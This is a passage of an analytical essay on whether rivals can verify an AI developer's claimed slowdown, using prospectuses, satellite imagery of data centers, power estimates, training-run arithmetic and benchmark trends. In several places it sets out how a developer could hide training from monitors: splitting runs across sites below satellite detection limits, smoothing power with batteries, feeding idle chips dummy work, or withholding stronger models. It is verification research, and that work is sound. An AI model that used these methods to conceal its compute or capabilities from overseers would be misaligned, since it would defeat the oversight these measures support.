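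The commitments also make a long slowdown less believable. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the compute, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn quotes Anthropic's warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet these bills. It could do that for a while by selling more of its existing models, but customers would have a reason to leave if competitors' models improved and its own did not. A rival might therefore believe a six-week delay but doubt a two-year one.

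### Why accounts are credible, and to whom

A false statement in a prospectus can be very expensive. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement is materially false or misleading. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, and its directors and underwriters can be liable too. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on its accuracy, so its credibility comes mainly from the threat of lawsuits. That threat is a clear case of tying hands, and it makes the delay in Anthropic's prospectus better evidence than the same sentence in a blog post would be.

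Securities law protects investors, however, so it helps a rival rule out a disguised failure more than it helps rule out secret training. Investors generally sue when they have lost money because a company was worth less than it had led them to believe. If Anthropic had passed off a failed training run as a security measure, and its shares fell when the truth came out, investors who had bought them would have a case. If it had secretly gone on training at full speed, the company might be worth more than those investors thought, and few of them would have a loss to sue over. Shareholders who sold too cheaply might have a claim under other rules, but that threat is weaker.

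US law protects forecasts more than statements about the past. Under a 1995 law, private plaintiffs can't successfully sue a listed company over a forecast if it came with meaningful warnings, or if they can't show that the company knew it was false. When Microsoft forecasts $170 billion of capex and then spends less, nobody can sue it merely for being wrong. This protection does not cover initial public offerings, so the forecasts in Anthropic's prospectus carried more legal risk than its ordinary guidance will.

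Private companies do not have to publish accounts, and a government may hide a project in its military budget. This gives Chinese officials an advantage over American ones, because they can read the filings of Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic, while an unlisted Chinese developer or a secret government program publishes nothing comparable. Anthropic's disclosures will also come too late to settle doubts about its latest delay. Its first annual report, covering the last quarter of 2026, is not due until the end of March 2027. Companies usually release their results sooner, but even then the training run that Anthropic moved to January should have been under way for weeks.

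### One bill for several uses

Even accurate accounts reveal little about how a developer divides its compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Only a minority of the research compute went into the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, and the rest went to experiments and other work that did not itself become a product. If that was typical, a company could cancel its next big training run and still spend most of its research budget.

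That estimate is now two years out of date, and the split may have changed as AI companies gained customers. Anthropic's filing allows a rough update. Global Data Center Hub puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, and Kahn puts the cost of serving its customers at $2.4 billion. If the $2.4 billion was all compute, the remaining $6.5 billion, or 73%, went to everything else, which may include free users as well as research. But the cost of serving customers may also include staff. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research and development alone, which is more than Global Data Center Hub's total. The larger number may include other research costs, such as salaries. A rival would have to resolve these uncertainties before it could detect a change in how much Anthropic spends on making its models more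 capable.

### A developer halves its capabilities compute

Suppose a developer rents all its compute for $6 billion a quarter, a little more than the $5.6 billion Anthropic paid in the second quarter of 2026. As an illustrative division, it spends $3.6 billion on making its models more capable, $0.6 billion on safety research and $1.8 billion on serving customers. If it halves its capabilities compute, it frees chips that rent for $1.8 billion a quarter. The effect on its accounts depends on what it does with those chips.

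| Use of the freed compute | Total compute bill | Cost of serving customers | Research compute | Supplier's revenue from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | $6.0bn | $1.8bn | $4.2bn | $6.0bn |
| Serve more customers | $6.0bn | $3.6bn | $2.4bn | $6.0bn |
| Do more safety research | $6.0bn | $1.8bn | $4.2bn | $6.0bn |
| Leave the chips idle but pay for them | $6.0bn | $1.8bn | $4.2bn | $6.0bn |
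| End part of the contract | $4.2bn | $1.8bn | $2.4bn | $4.2bn |

If the developer moves the chips to safety research or leaves them idle, nothing changes in anyone's accounts. Idle chips would probably still count as a research cost. If it uses the chips to serve more customers, its total spending and the supplier's revenue stay the same, but some of the cost moves from research and development to cost of revenue, which US companies report separately. A rival might notice the shift but would not know the reason for it, because a company that had just finished a large training run or gained many customers would report much the same thing. Research and development also includes salaries, which can hide a fall in compute spending.

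Ending part of the contract produces the clearest change in the accounts, but the change takes months to appear. If the developer gave 90 days' notice on 1 January, on terms like those in Anthropic's SpaceX agreement, the lower bill would start in April, the first full quarter at the lower rate would end in June, and the results would come out in late July or August. A rival relying on accounts would learn of the cut about seven months after the decision, while the leading American developers are usually a few months apart.

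The supplier's accounts would hardly help rivals detect a slowdown. Amazon's cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 37% more than a year earlier, according to Cailian Press (财联社). That growth averages nearly $3 billion a quarter, so losing $1.8 billion of business would show up as one quarter of slower growth. If Amazon found another customer for the chips, the loss would not show up at all.

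Growth can also hide the cut in the developer's own figures. Anthropic's compute cost rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second. If a company growing at that rate halved the share of compute spending it used for capabilities, from 60% to 30%, the amount would fall by only 15%, from about $2.0 billion to $1.7 billion. Another quarter of similar growth would raise it well above $2.0 billion. A lower bill would not necessarily mean a slowdown, either, because Anthropic expects to replace its short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity and could pay less for the same number of chips.

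### Reading a cut in guidance

Because accounts are published late, a rival may look to guidance for an earlier warning of a slowdown. In October 2026, Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion, or about 3%. Fitzgerald attributed the cut to other companies' delays in delivering capacity, so Microsoft presumably still wanted that capacity.

Weak demand or expensive credit would produce the same kind of cut. Credit matters more than it used to because the largest technology companies no longer pay for everything out of their profits. Alphabet's debt rose by 111% in the first half of 2026, to $98 billion, 李 reports, and in the second quarter the company had negative free cash flow for the first time since it listed more than twenty years ago. If interest rates rose sharply, several companies might cut their spending at once, which would be easy to mistake for coordinated restraint.

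A guidance cut could even be evidence against restraint. A company that wants to slow its research can keep buying chips and use them to serve customers, whereas a company that is losing customers has little reason to buy more. Suppose a restrained company has a 20% chance of cutting its guidance in a given year and a company with weak demand has a 60% chance. By Bayes' rule, a cut would then divide the odds of restraint relative to weak demand by three. These percentages are guesses, but a cut seems more likely under weak demand than under restraint for any company that sells compute or AI services as well as developing models.

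A rival can narrow down the reasons for a spending cut by checking demand, credit conditions and deliveries. Weak demand should show up in slower revenue growth and falling prices, and expensive credit should affect other borrowers. Late deliveries tend to push spending into the following year, so next year's guidance should rise. Restraint becomes more plausible if a company cuts spending while customers are waiting, credit is cheap and suppliers have chips to sell. Even then, the company might be responding to its shareholders. When Alphabet raised its capex plans in July, its shares fell 7%. If investors reward a company for spending less, it could make the cut with little sacrifice while only pretending to show restraint.

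A real cut in capital spending also wouldn't slow the developer down immediately. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that data centers usually take about two years to start earning revenue. The developer would still have its existing chips and those already on order, so it could release its next model on time.

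## Chips, data centers and electricity seen from outside

Rivals can often see a developer's new data centers before the spending appears in financial accounts. A large AI data center needs land, a power supply and enough cooling equipment to remove the heat from tens of thousands of chips, and most of this is visible in satellite images. In the United States, local governments also publish many of the permits. The evidence is strongest on whether a site exists, weaker on whether it is running, and weakest on what it is computing.

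### From a cleared field to a number of chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group finds and measures data centers. The group looks for candidates in news reports, company announcements, other databases and social media posts. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

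Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when a company clears land and when the roofs go on. For finer detail, Epoch buys commercial images in which one pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. At that resolution, its researchers can tell a data center from a warehouse by the cooling units, rows of diesel backup generators and electrical substation.

Permits provide some details that the images don't show. Backup generators pollute the air, so their owner normally needs an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and their power. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, but this is becoming less common at the largest AI data centers. The permit application may also include blueprints and the owner's name.

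Grid connections are an incomplete sign of a data center's activity, because a site can start running before it has one. SpaceXAI powered up its Colossus 2 data center near Memphis with gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get regulatory approval faster, according to TechSpot. Anyone watching only the Tennessee grid would have underestimated the site, but Epoch saw the turbines and their connections in satellite images.

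The number of cooling units leads to an estimate of power. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its size and its number of fans. It then calculates:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit that gave the flow of cooling water implied almost exactly the same figure. The cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so estimating IT power, the power available to the computing equipment, requires dividing the cooling capacity by a factor that accounts for this extra heat.

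To work out which chips a site contains, Epoch uses chip sales to estimate what each company has bought, and assumes that the chips enter service about three months after the sale. It then calculates the number of chips by dividing the site's IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power for servers and the network. For many chips this is 1.74 times the chip's rated power, so a site with 100 megawatts of IT power, filled with 1,000-watt chips, would hold about 57,000 of them. Epoch converts the total into "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

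Epoch's estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It made a larger error with Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which it first put at 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. It had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Epoch does better where it can compare several sources. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six separate estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

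Colossus 2 was the largest known site by power in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. By November, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves Anthropic, had overtaken it, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The table compares the four most powerful American sites in Epoch AI's database with the Chinese site in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The last column shows power divided by compute.

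| Site | Chip owner | IT power | H100 equivalents | Power per H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 kW |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 0.85 kW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 kW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 | 0.83 kW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.10 kW |

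Power is a poor measure of compute unless the observer also knows the type of chip. Colossus 2 has more compute than New Carlisle with less power. Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much power as those at Colossus 2 for the same peak speed, so an observer who assumed the Huawei chips at Horinger were equally efficient would greatly overestimate its compute.

### Does the site exist?

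On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database then had 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Compute missing from the database is not necessarily secret, because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and many smaller sites attract no news coverage. Other countries also publish fewer permits than the United States, so Chinese observers can learn more about American sites than American observers can about Chinese ones.

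*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the lower limit for detecting a data center by satellite at about 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s. A site of that size can fit into a fairly small building but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a small building with a row of them stands out. A 1-megawatt data center can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and a 100-kilowatt one fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

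The 10-megawatt detection limit comes from only one open study, in which an image classifier found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller ones.

Electricity records could narrow the search for a hidden AI site, but only to a long list. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts (70% confidence interval), which is probably an undercount. An observer would have to sort through all of them, along with other customers whose demand is high and steady, such as smelters, paper mills and the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. A site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records at all.

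All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Chip sales give a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million AI chips produced, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and smaller companies and unknown buyers owned the remaining 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. No hidden cluster could be much bigger than that, but a million chips is more than most of the world's largest known sites contain.

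In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart give no detection rate for secret data centers, but they think searching for them is so unpromising that they would track chips instead. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so the supply chain is easier to monitor than the world's buildings. Distributed training, in which chips in several places work on one model, also makes looking for a single large site less useful. But Scher and Thiergart want to follow each chip after its sale, which requires inspectors or tamper-resistant chips and therefore the other side's cooperation.

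A private company would have more trouble than a state keeping a data center secret. Its chip supplier, its builders and the local government would all know about it, and some of them deal with its competitors. So a rival company probably has less reason to worry about hidden data centers than about undisclosed work in the ones it already knows about.

### Is it running?

Epoch AI's record of Horinger shows how satellite images can help outsiders tell whether a building is operating. In an image from June 2025, the fans on one building's cooling towers left coloured streaks. Satellite cameras record different colours a moment apart, so a moving blade appears in a slightly different place in each colour, and Epoch concluded that the building was operating. In March 2026, water vapour hung over that building's towers but not over its newer neighbour, which still had a crane above it. By 12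 May, the neighbour's fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

This is good evidence that a particular building was working on a particular day, but Epoch had only seven high-resolution images of the campus by late August 2026. A building could shut down for a month between two images without anyone noticing. A rival that cared about one site could order images more often. Epoch also sometimes uses drone video and thermal images. Private clients can buy data center tracking from the firm SemiAnalysis, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

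An outside observer who sees cooling fans turning cannot tell how hard the chips are working. Epoch's headline figures are for capacity, and average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. A site could therefore cut its load by a quarter, from 80% of capacity to 60%, and remain within the usual range. The utility's meter would record the change, but a competitor has no right to the readings. A state could try to pick up vibrations, noise or electromagnetic emissions from the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the sensors have to be near the site, so they can help check a suspected facility but not find one.

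### What is it computing?

An observer first has to find out who is using the chips. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret, and several customers can share a site. Worldwide chip sales don't show how much compute the leading developers use. Epoch AI judged that together they were probably using less than half of the world's AI compute in May 2026.

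Even if an observer knows who is using a data center, the site looks the same from orbit whether it is training a model or serving customers. The two can use electricity in different patterns. During pretraining, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power demand can rise and fall together within seconds. Customers' requests arrive independently and more often during the working day. A single satellite image cannot show either pattern, so the observer would need detailed readings from a meter.

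Scher and Thiergart think that working out what chips are doing from measurements such as power consumption is "likely difficult" when a well-resourced state is trying to deceive the observer. The operator could use batteries to smooth out swings in power consumption, or give idle chips meaningless calculations to do. Classification might become feasible if the observer had temporary access to the code, because that would provide labelled examples for comparison. Intercepting communications would not help much because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the data center's internal network.

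Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to distinguish training from serving customers. In much of reinforcement learning, the model generates answers for the developer to score, and it also generates answers when it serves customers. If a developer stopped pretraining and used the same chips for reinforcement learning, its electricity use might look like that of a company that had switched to serving customers.

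A shift of compute from research to serving customers is just as hard to see. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, a 70% cut, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. The idle share stays at 7%, so the data centers' cooling fans would run much as before.

### The size of one training run

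How much of a site a training run occupies depends on the total number of operations it needs. The time it takes is:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × effective speed per chip)

Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and uses 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power. That speed is about a fifth of an H100's peak with 8-bit numbers, which allows for the time chips spend waiting for data and for one another.

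| Chips | Time for 10^26 operations | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 1,300 MW |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 130 MW |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 13 MW |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.3 MW |

Epoch's usual allowances for networking and cooling would raise the 130 megawatts to between 180 and 210 for the whole facility. The servers use about 90 gigawatt-hours in every row, because using a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long. At full capacity, the computers at the 96 sites in Epoch's database would use that much in about six hours.

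A month-long run on 100,000 H100 equivalents would take up about 9% of Colossus 2. The uncertainty in Epoch's estimate of the site's power is much larger. The estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 680 to 1,320 megawatts. Even an exact measurement of the site's total power would not reveal the run if the chips would otherwise have been serving customers.

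A secret training run could also be small enough to hide. A run on 10,000 chips would need 13 megawatts, just above the size at which satellites begin to miss data centers, but it would take most of a year. To finish sooner, a developer might split the run across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6.5 megawatts, below that threshold. The run would take about a month if distributed training were as efficient as training in one place, though in practice it would probably take longer.

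These calculations became more relevant on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of the models below that figure set performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). In an online discussion the next day, backslashN said that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish had confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Training a model near the frontier can therefore take less than a month on 100,000 chips.

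Outsiders had guessed higher. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from public information, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3×10^26 operations. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov halved an estimate of how many chips had trained the models. Observers had seen the data centers, but they still had to guess how many of the chips were used to train one model and how efficiently they were used.

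backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because a cheaper run needs fewer chips and is easier to hide. The disclosure probably does not make a secret frontier project quite that easy. Nesov pointed out that "most" models leaves room for the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. The figure also covers only the training of a finished model and not the experiments and other research, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A company pretending to slow down would have to hide that work as well as the run.

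The trend still makes concealment easier. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 make pretraining about three times as efficient. If so, a result that used to need 10,000 chips for 290 days would need about 3,300 chips over the same period, drawing roughly 4 megawatts. Satellites can't reliably find a site that small, even if nobody tries to disguise it.

### Which slowdowns are visible

The easiest slowdown to see is a halt in construction. Cranes stop moving, roofs stay unfinished, and new cooling units don't arrive. A rival could notice this within weeks from free images, long before the change appeared in anyone's financial accounts. The halt would also be an early sign of a slowdown, since the largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

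Rivals that saw construction halt would still not know why. In January 2025 Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin, and Epoch took this to mean that the site would take longer than planned. By November 2026 Fairwater Wisconsin was the largest planned AI data center in Epoch's ranking, with a projected 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A rival that had taken the pause for restraint would have been wrong. A pause at a rented site is even more ambiguous, because the developer may not have made the decision. If construction stopped at New Carlisle, the decision could be Amazon's rather than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could rent chips elsewhere.

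A delay to a training run in an existing data center is almost impossible to see from outside. Nesov guesses that the run Anthropic moved to January will need about 1.5×10^27 operations. At the speed assumed above, that would take all 818,000 H100 equivalents at New Carlisle about 53 days. Satellite evidence can narrow down where such a run could take place, because few known sites could finish it within two months. But Anthropic has told investors that customers want more compute than it can supply, so the chips would presumably be busy during the delay. A rival would see the same working fans whether Anthropic was serving customers, running reinforcement learning or secretly pretraining on schedule, so even more frequent pictures would hardly help it distinguish restraint from concealment.

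A developer could make its slowdown visible by switching off the chips it would have used. Training a large model produces heat, so repeated images of idle fans and cold cooling towers would be hard to fake. But the developer would lose the income from those chips while they were off. The rival would also have to check that the developer had not rented replacements, and Epoch has not yet mapped roughly half of the world's AI compute.

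## Model releases and measured capability

A rival that cannot tell which model a data center is training can at least test the models that developers release. Once a developer sells access to a model, a rival can buy access, test the model on its own problems and compare the answers with those of its own systems. The results show the minimum capability the developer had reached by the release date, but not how much compute the training took, when it finished or whether the developer has a better model it hasn't released.

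A rival that tracked only top scores would also miss progress in efficiency. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its best model, on 3 September 2026. By 17 November, its GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### Many benchmarks, one score

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for AI models. Weak models score near 0% and strong ones near 100%, so any single benchmark can track progress only for a while. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. A score that high shows that the model's ability exceeds what the benchmark can measure, but not by how much.

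Epoch AI gets around this by combining many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, so that the following formula fits all the known scores as well as possible:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

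A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A benchmark's slope sets how fast the score rises with capability around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so a model at 140 should score 25% and a model at 150 should score 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, so the expected score rises only from 39% to 59% over the same range.

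The scale is arbitrary, with Epoch AI setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%. It fits all the models' scores together, so an old model's score can change when new results arrive. Epoch AI also warns that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks and may report only flattering results. To limit selective reporting, it runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards.

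### Trend and release intervals

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Thirteen models set a new record between 12 September 2024 and 9 June 2026, or one every 53 days on average.

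OpenAI made ten of the thirteen. If it had slowed down alone, its competitors would still have set records, so the overall trend is a poor guide to what any one company is doing. A rival has to compare each company's models with that company's earlier ones. The table counts the models in Epoch AI's data that beat their developer's previous best between August 2025 and mid-August 2026. Each wait is the time between one company best and the next.

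| Developer | New company bests | Average wait | Longest wait | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 | 53 days | 65 days | 161.7 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 55 days | 75 days | 162.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 3 | 133 days | 223 days | 156.2 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 145 days | 175 days | 157.1 |
| Meta | 3 | 162 days | 367 days | 155.2 |

A long period without a higher score is weak evidence that a developer has slowed down. Meta went a year without improving on its best score, then released a model that scored almost 20 points higher. OpenAI's best score did not improve for 133 days after April 2026, twice its longest wait in the table. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the model that ended the wait, scored 166. The existing trend would have predicted about 165. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, nobody beat its score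 for almost a year, although no leading developer was proposing to slow down at the time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run.

Frequent releases are also weak evidence of a fast pace. In the 75 days from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2, OpenAI also released GPT-6 Sol and Luna and published safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra (2026). According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, the company trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's to offer much of the same ability at lower prices. A company could keep up a schedule like this for months after slowing its research.

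### How long a halving of pace takes to detect

The paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), proposed using it to detect sudden accelerations, and the same approach works for a slowdown. The rival fits a straight line to the scores of new models and compares its slope with the old one. Scores scatter around any line, so a slope from only a few models may be well off. If n releases fall evenly over T years, and their scores scatter around the line by σ points, the standard error of the slope (the typical size of the mistake) is roughly:

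standard error = σ√(12/n) ÷ T

Doubling the number of releases in the same period reduces the error by a factor of 1.4. Waiting twice as long at the same release rate reduces it by a factor of 2.8, because the rival observes more models over a longer period.

The scores of Epoch's thirteen record models rise by 14.2 points a year, with a scatter of about 1.2 points. Suppose the pace halves to 7.1 points a year and records still arrive every 53 days. After six months, a rival has three or four new records, and the pace measured from them has a standard error of 4.5 points a year. The drop of 7.1 points a year is only 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The drop reaches two standard errors, a common threshold, after seven months. The rival then has only an even chance of detecting the slowdown, because the measured pace is as likely to be too high as too low. An 80% chance requires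 a drop of about 2.8 standard errors, which takes almost nine months.

Releases can reveal a slowdown only once the first model made at the slower pace comes out. Until then, the developer releases models it had already trained. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that charts Kaplan published on 4 December 2026 included an Anthropic model dated August that the company had still not released. The last column of the table therefore adds three months for this delay, which may be too few.

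| Change of pace | Even chance of detection | 80% chance | 80% chance, with three months before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pace, a record every 53 days | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| Half the pace, a record every 106 days | 9 months | 11 months | 14 months |
| Three quarters of the pace, a record every 53 days | 11 months | 14 months | 17 months |

The results for a single company are similar if it releases models often. Anthropic improved on its own best score eight times from May 2025 to June 2026. Those scores rise by about 17 points a year with a scatter of 1.6 points, so a rival would have an even chance of detecting a halving of that rate after seven and a half months. Google DeepMind would typically have set only one or two new bests in that time, too few to fit a useful trend line.

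A rival that knows when the slowdown is supposed to have begun can detect it sooner by extending the earlier trend line and checking how far below it each new model scores. After four months at half pace, a model should score 2.4 points below the line, or twice the usual scatter. This method would shorten the wait to perhaps seven or eight months, including the delay before release, but raise the risk of a false alarm. GPT-5 Pro, for example, scored 2.1 points below the line in October 2025, but the record score was back on the line by December. A single six-week delay would lower a model's score by about 1.6 points at the current pace, so a rival could not distinguish it from an ordinary disappointing model.

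Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so even with more than a year and a half of later data, researchers looking for the change could only place it within a 17-month window.

A rival's conclusion can also depend on which index it uses. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier. That is nearly twice the usual pace, so a rival could have concluded that OpenAI was speeding up. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored both models at 61 on another index, from which a rival could have concluded that OpenAI had stalled. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) similarly found that progress had sped up on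 three measures but not on a fourth, an index of WeirdML results. Those three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a deeper objection. The spacing of points on Epoch's index comes from the assumptions of the statistical model, so a step from 150 to 160 need not be the same increase in ability as one from 140 to 150. Half the pace on the index may therefore not be half the pace of anything a rival cares about. Epoch offers one rough conversion. When it launched the index, five points corresponded to about a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete, as measured by METR, an independent evaluator. If that still holds, 14 points a year means a doubling about every four months, and half that pace means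 one about every eight and a half months.

Even a correct index score leaves out differences that matter in practice. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested models on Epoch's own work and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on these tests, although the two were roughly level on the index.

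### Models that outsiders cannot test

A rival can measure only what a developer releases, and in late 2026 the leading developers were holding back their best models. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report drawing on more than two dozen sources, found that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. People inside both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and OpenAI acknowledged that new safety requirements could slow its releases. A rival that tests only public models will underestimate the developer's capabilities, whatever the reason for withholding the stronger ones.

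Kaplan's charts showed part of the gap between Anthropic's public and unreleased models. 机器之心 counted three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

Developers can also reveal what a model can do without releasing it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. An Anthropic mathematician later used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Developers have also revealed capabilities unintentionally. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, a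 platform for sharing AI models.

Rivals could use OpenAI's manuscripts to get a rough idea of how far ahead the hidden model was, by giving the same problems to OpenAI's public models and counting how many they solved. But this would measure the gap only in mathematics, and a model's abilities can be uneven. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics, a record, but 164 for software engineering, three points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The manuscripts also don't include the date OpenAI finished training the model, so a rival cannot tell whether it was evidence of fast recent progress or had been in use for months.

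### When releases and development diverge

Suppose a developer whose best public model scores 166 stops releasing models but keeps improving them internally by 14 points a year. After a year, its best internal model scores 180, but its best public model still scores 166. A rival that relied on releases would conclude that development had stopped, and would grow more confident of this every month. This could happen without any intent to deceive, for example if the developer withheld its models for safety reasons.

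Rivals can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real slowdown, because the developer is still releasing models it finished earlier. Suppose its best internal model is five points ahead of its best public one, and it halves the pace of development. It could keep raising its public score at the old rate of 14.2 points a year for more than eight months, with its internal lead shrinking by 7.1 points a year. Public scores would then start to rise more slowly, and a rival fitting a line to them would need another seven months to have an even chance of noticing. A company that wanted others to follow its example would have to slow its releases as well, and would lose sales by doing so.

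Reinforcement learning can raise scores without better pretraining, so a delay to pretraining alone might not show up in releases. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) reports from Kaplan's data that Anthropic's score on its own version of the index rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 15 points a year, with almost no change in pretraining loss.

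Later releases can still help a rival check an earlier claim. If a company says it has worked at half pace for a year, its next model should score about seven points below the old trend. A score on the old trend would cast serious doubt on the claim, unless the company had built the model before the slowdown and held it back. A low score would be less conclusive, because a company pretending to slow down could release a weaker model and withhold its best one.

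## Hiring, publications and word from insiders

A developer can keep a model private, but many of its employees will still know whether the company has slowed down. Rivals can follow these people through job advertisements, career moves and research papers, and can sometimes talk to them. Employees often know why a company changed its plans, which a power estimate or a test score cannot show, but little of what they know reaches rivals quickly.

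### Job advertisements, headcount and staff moves

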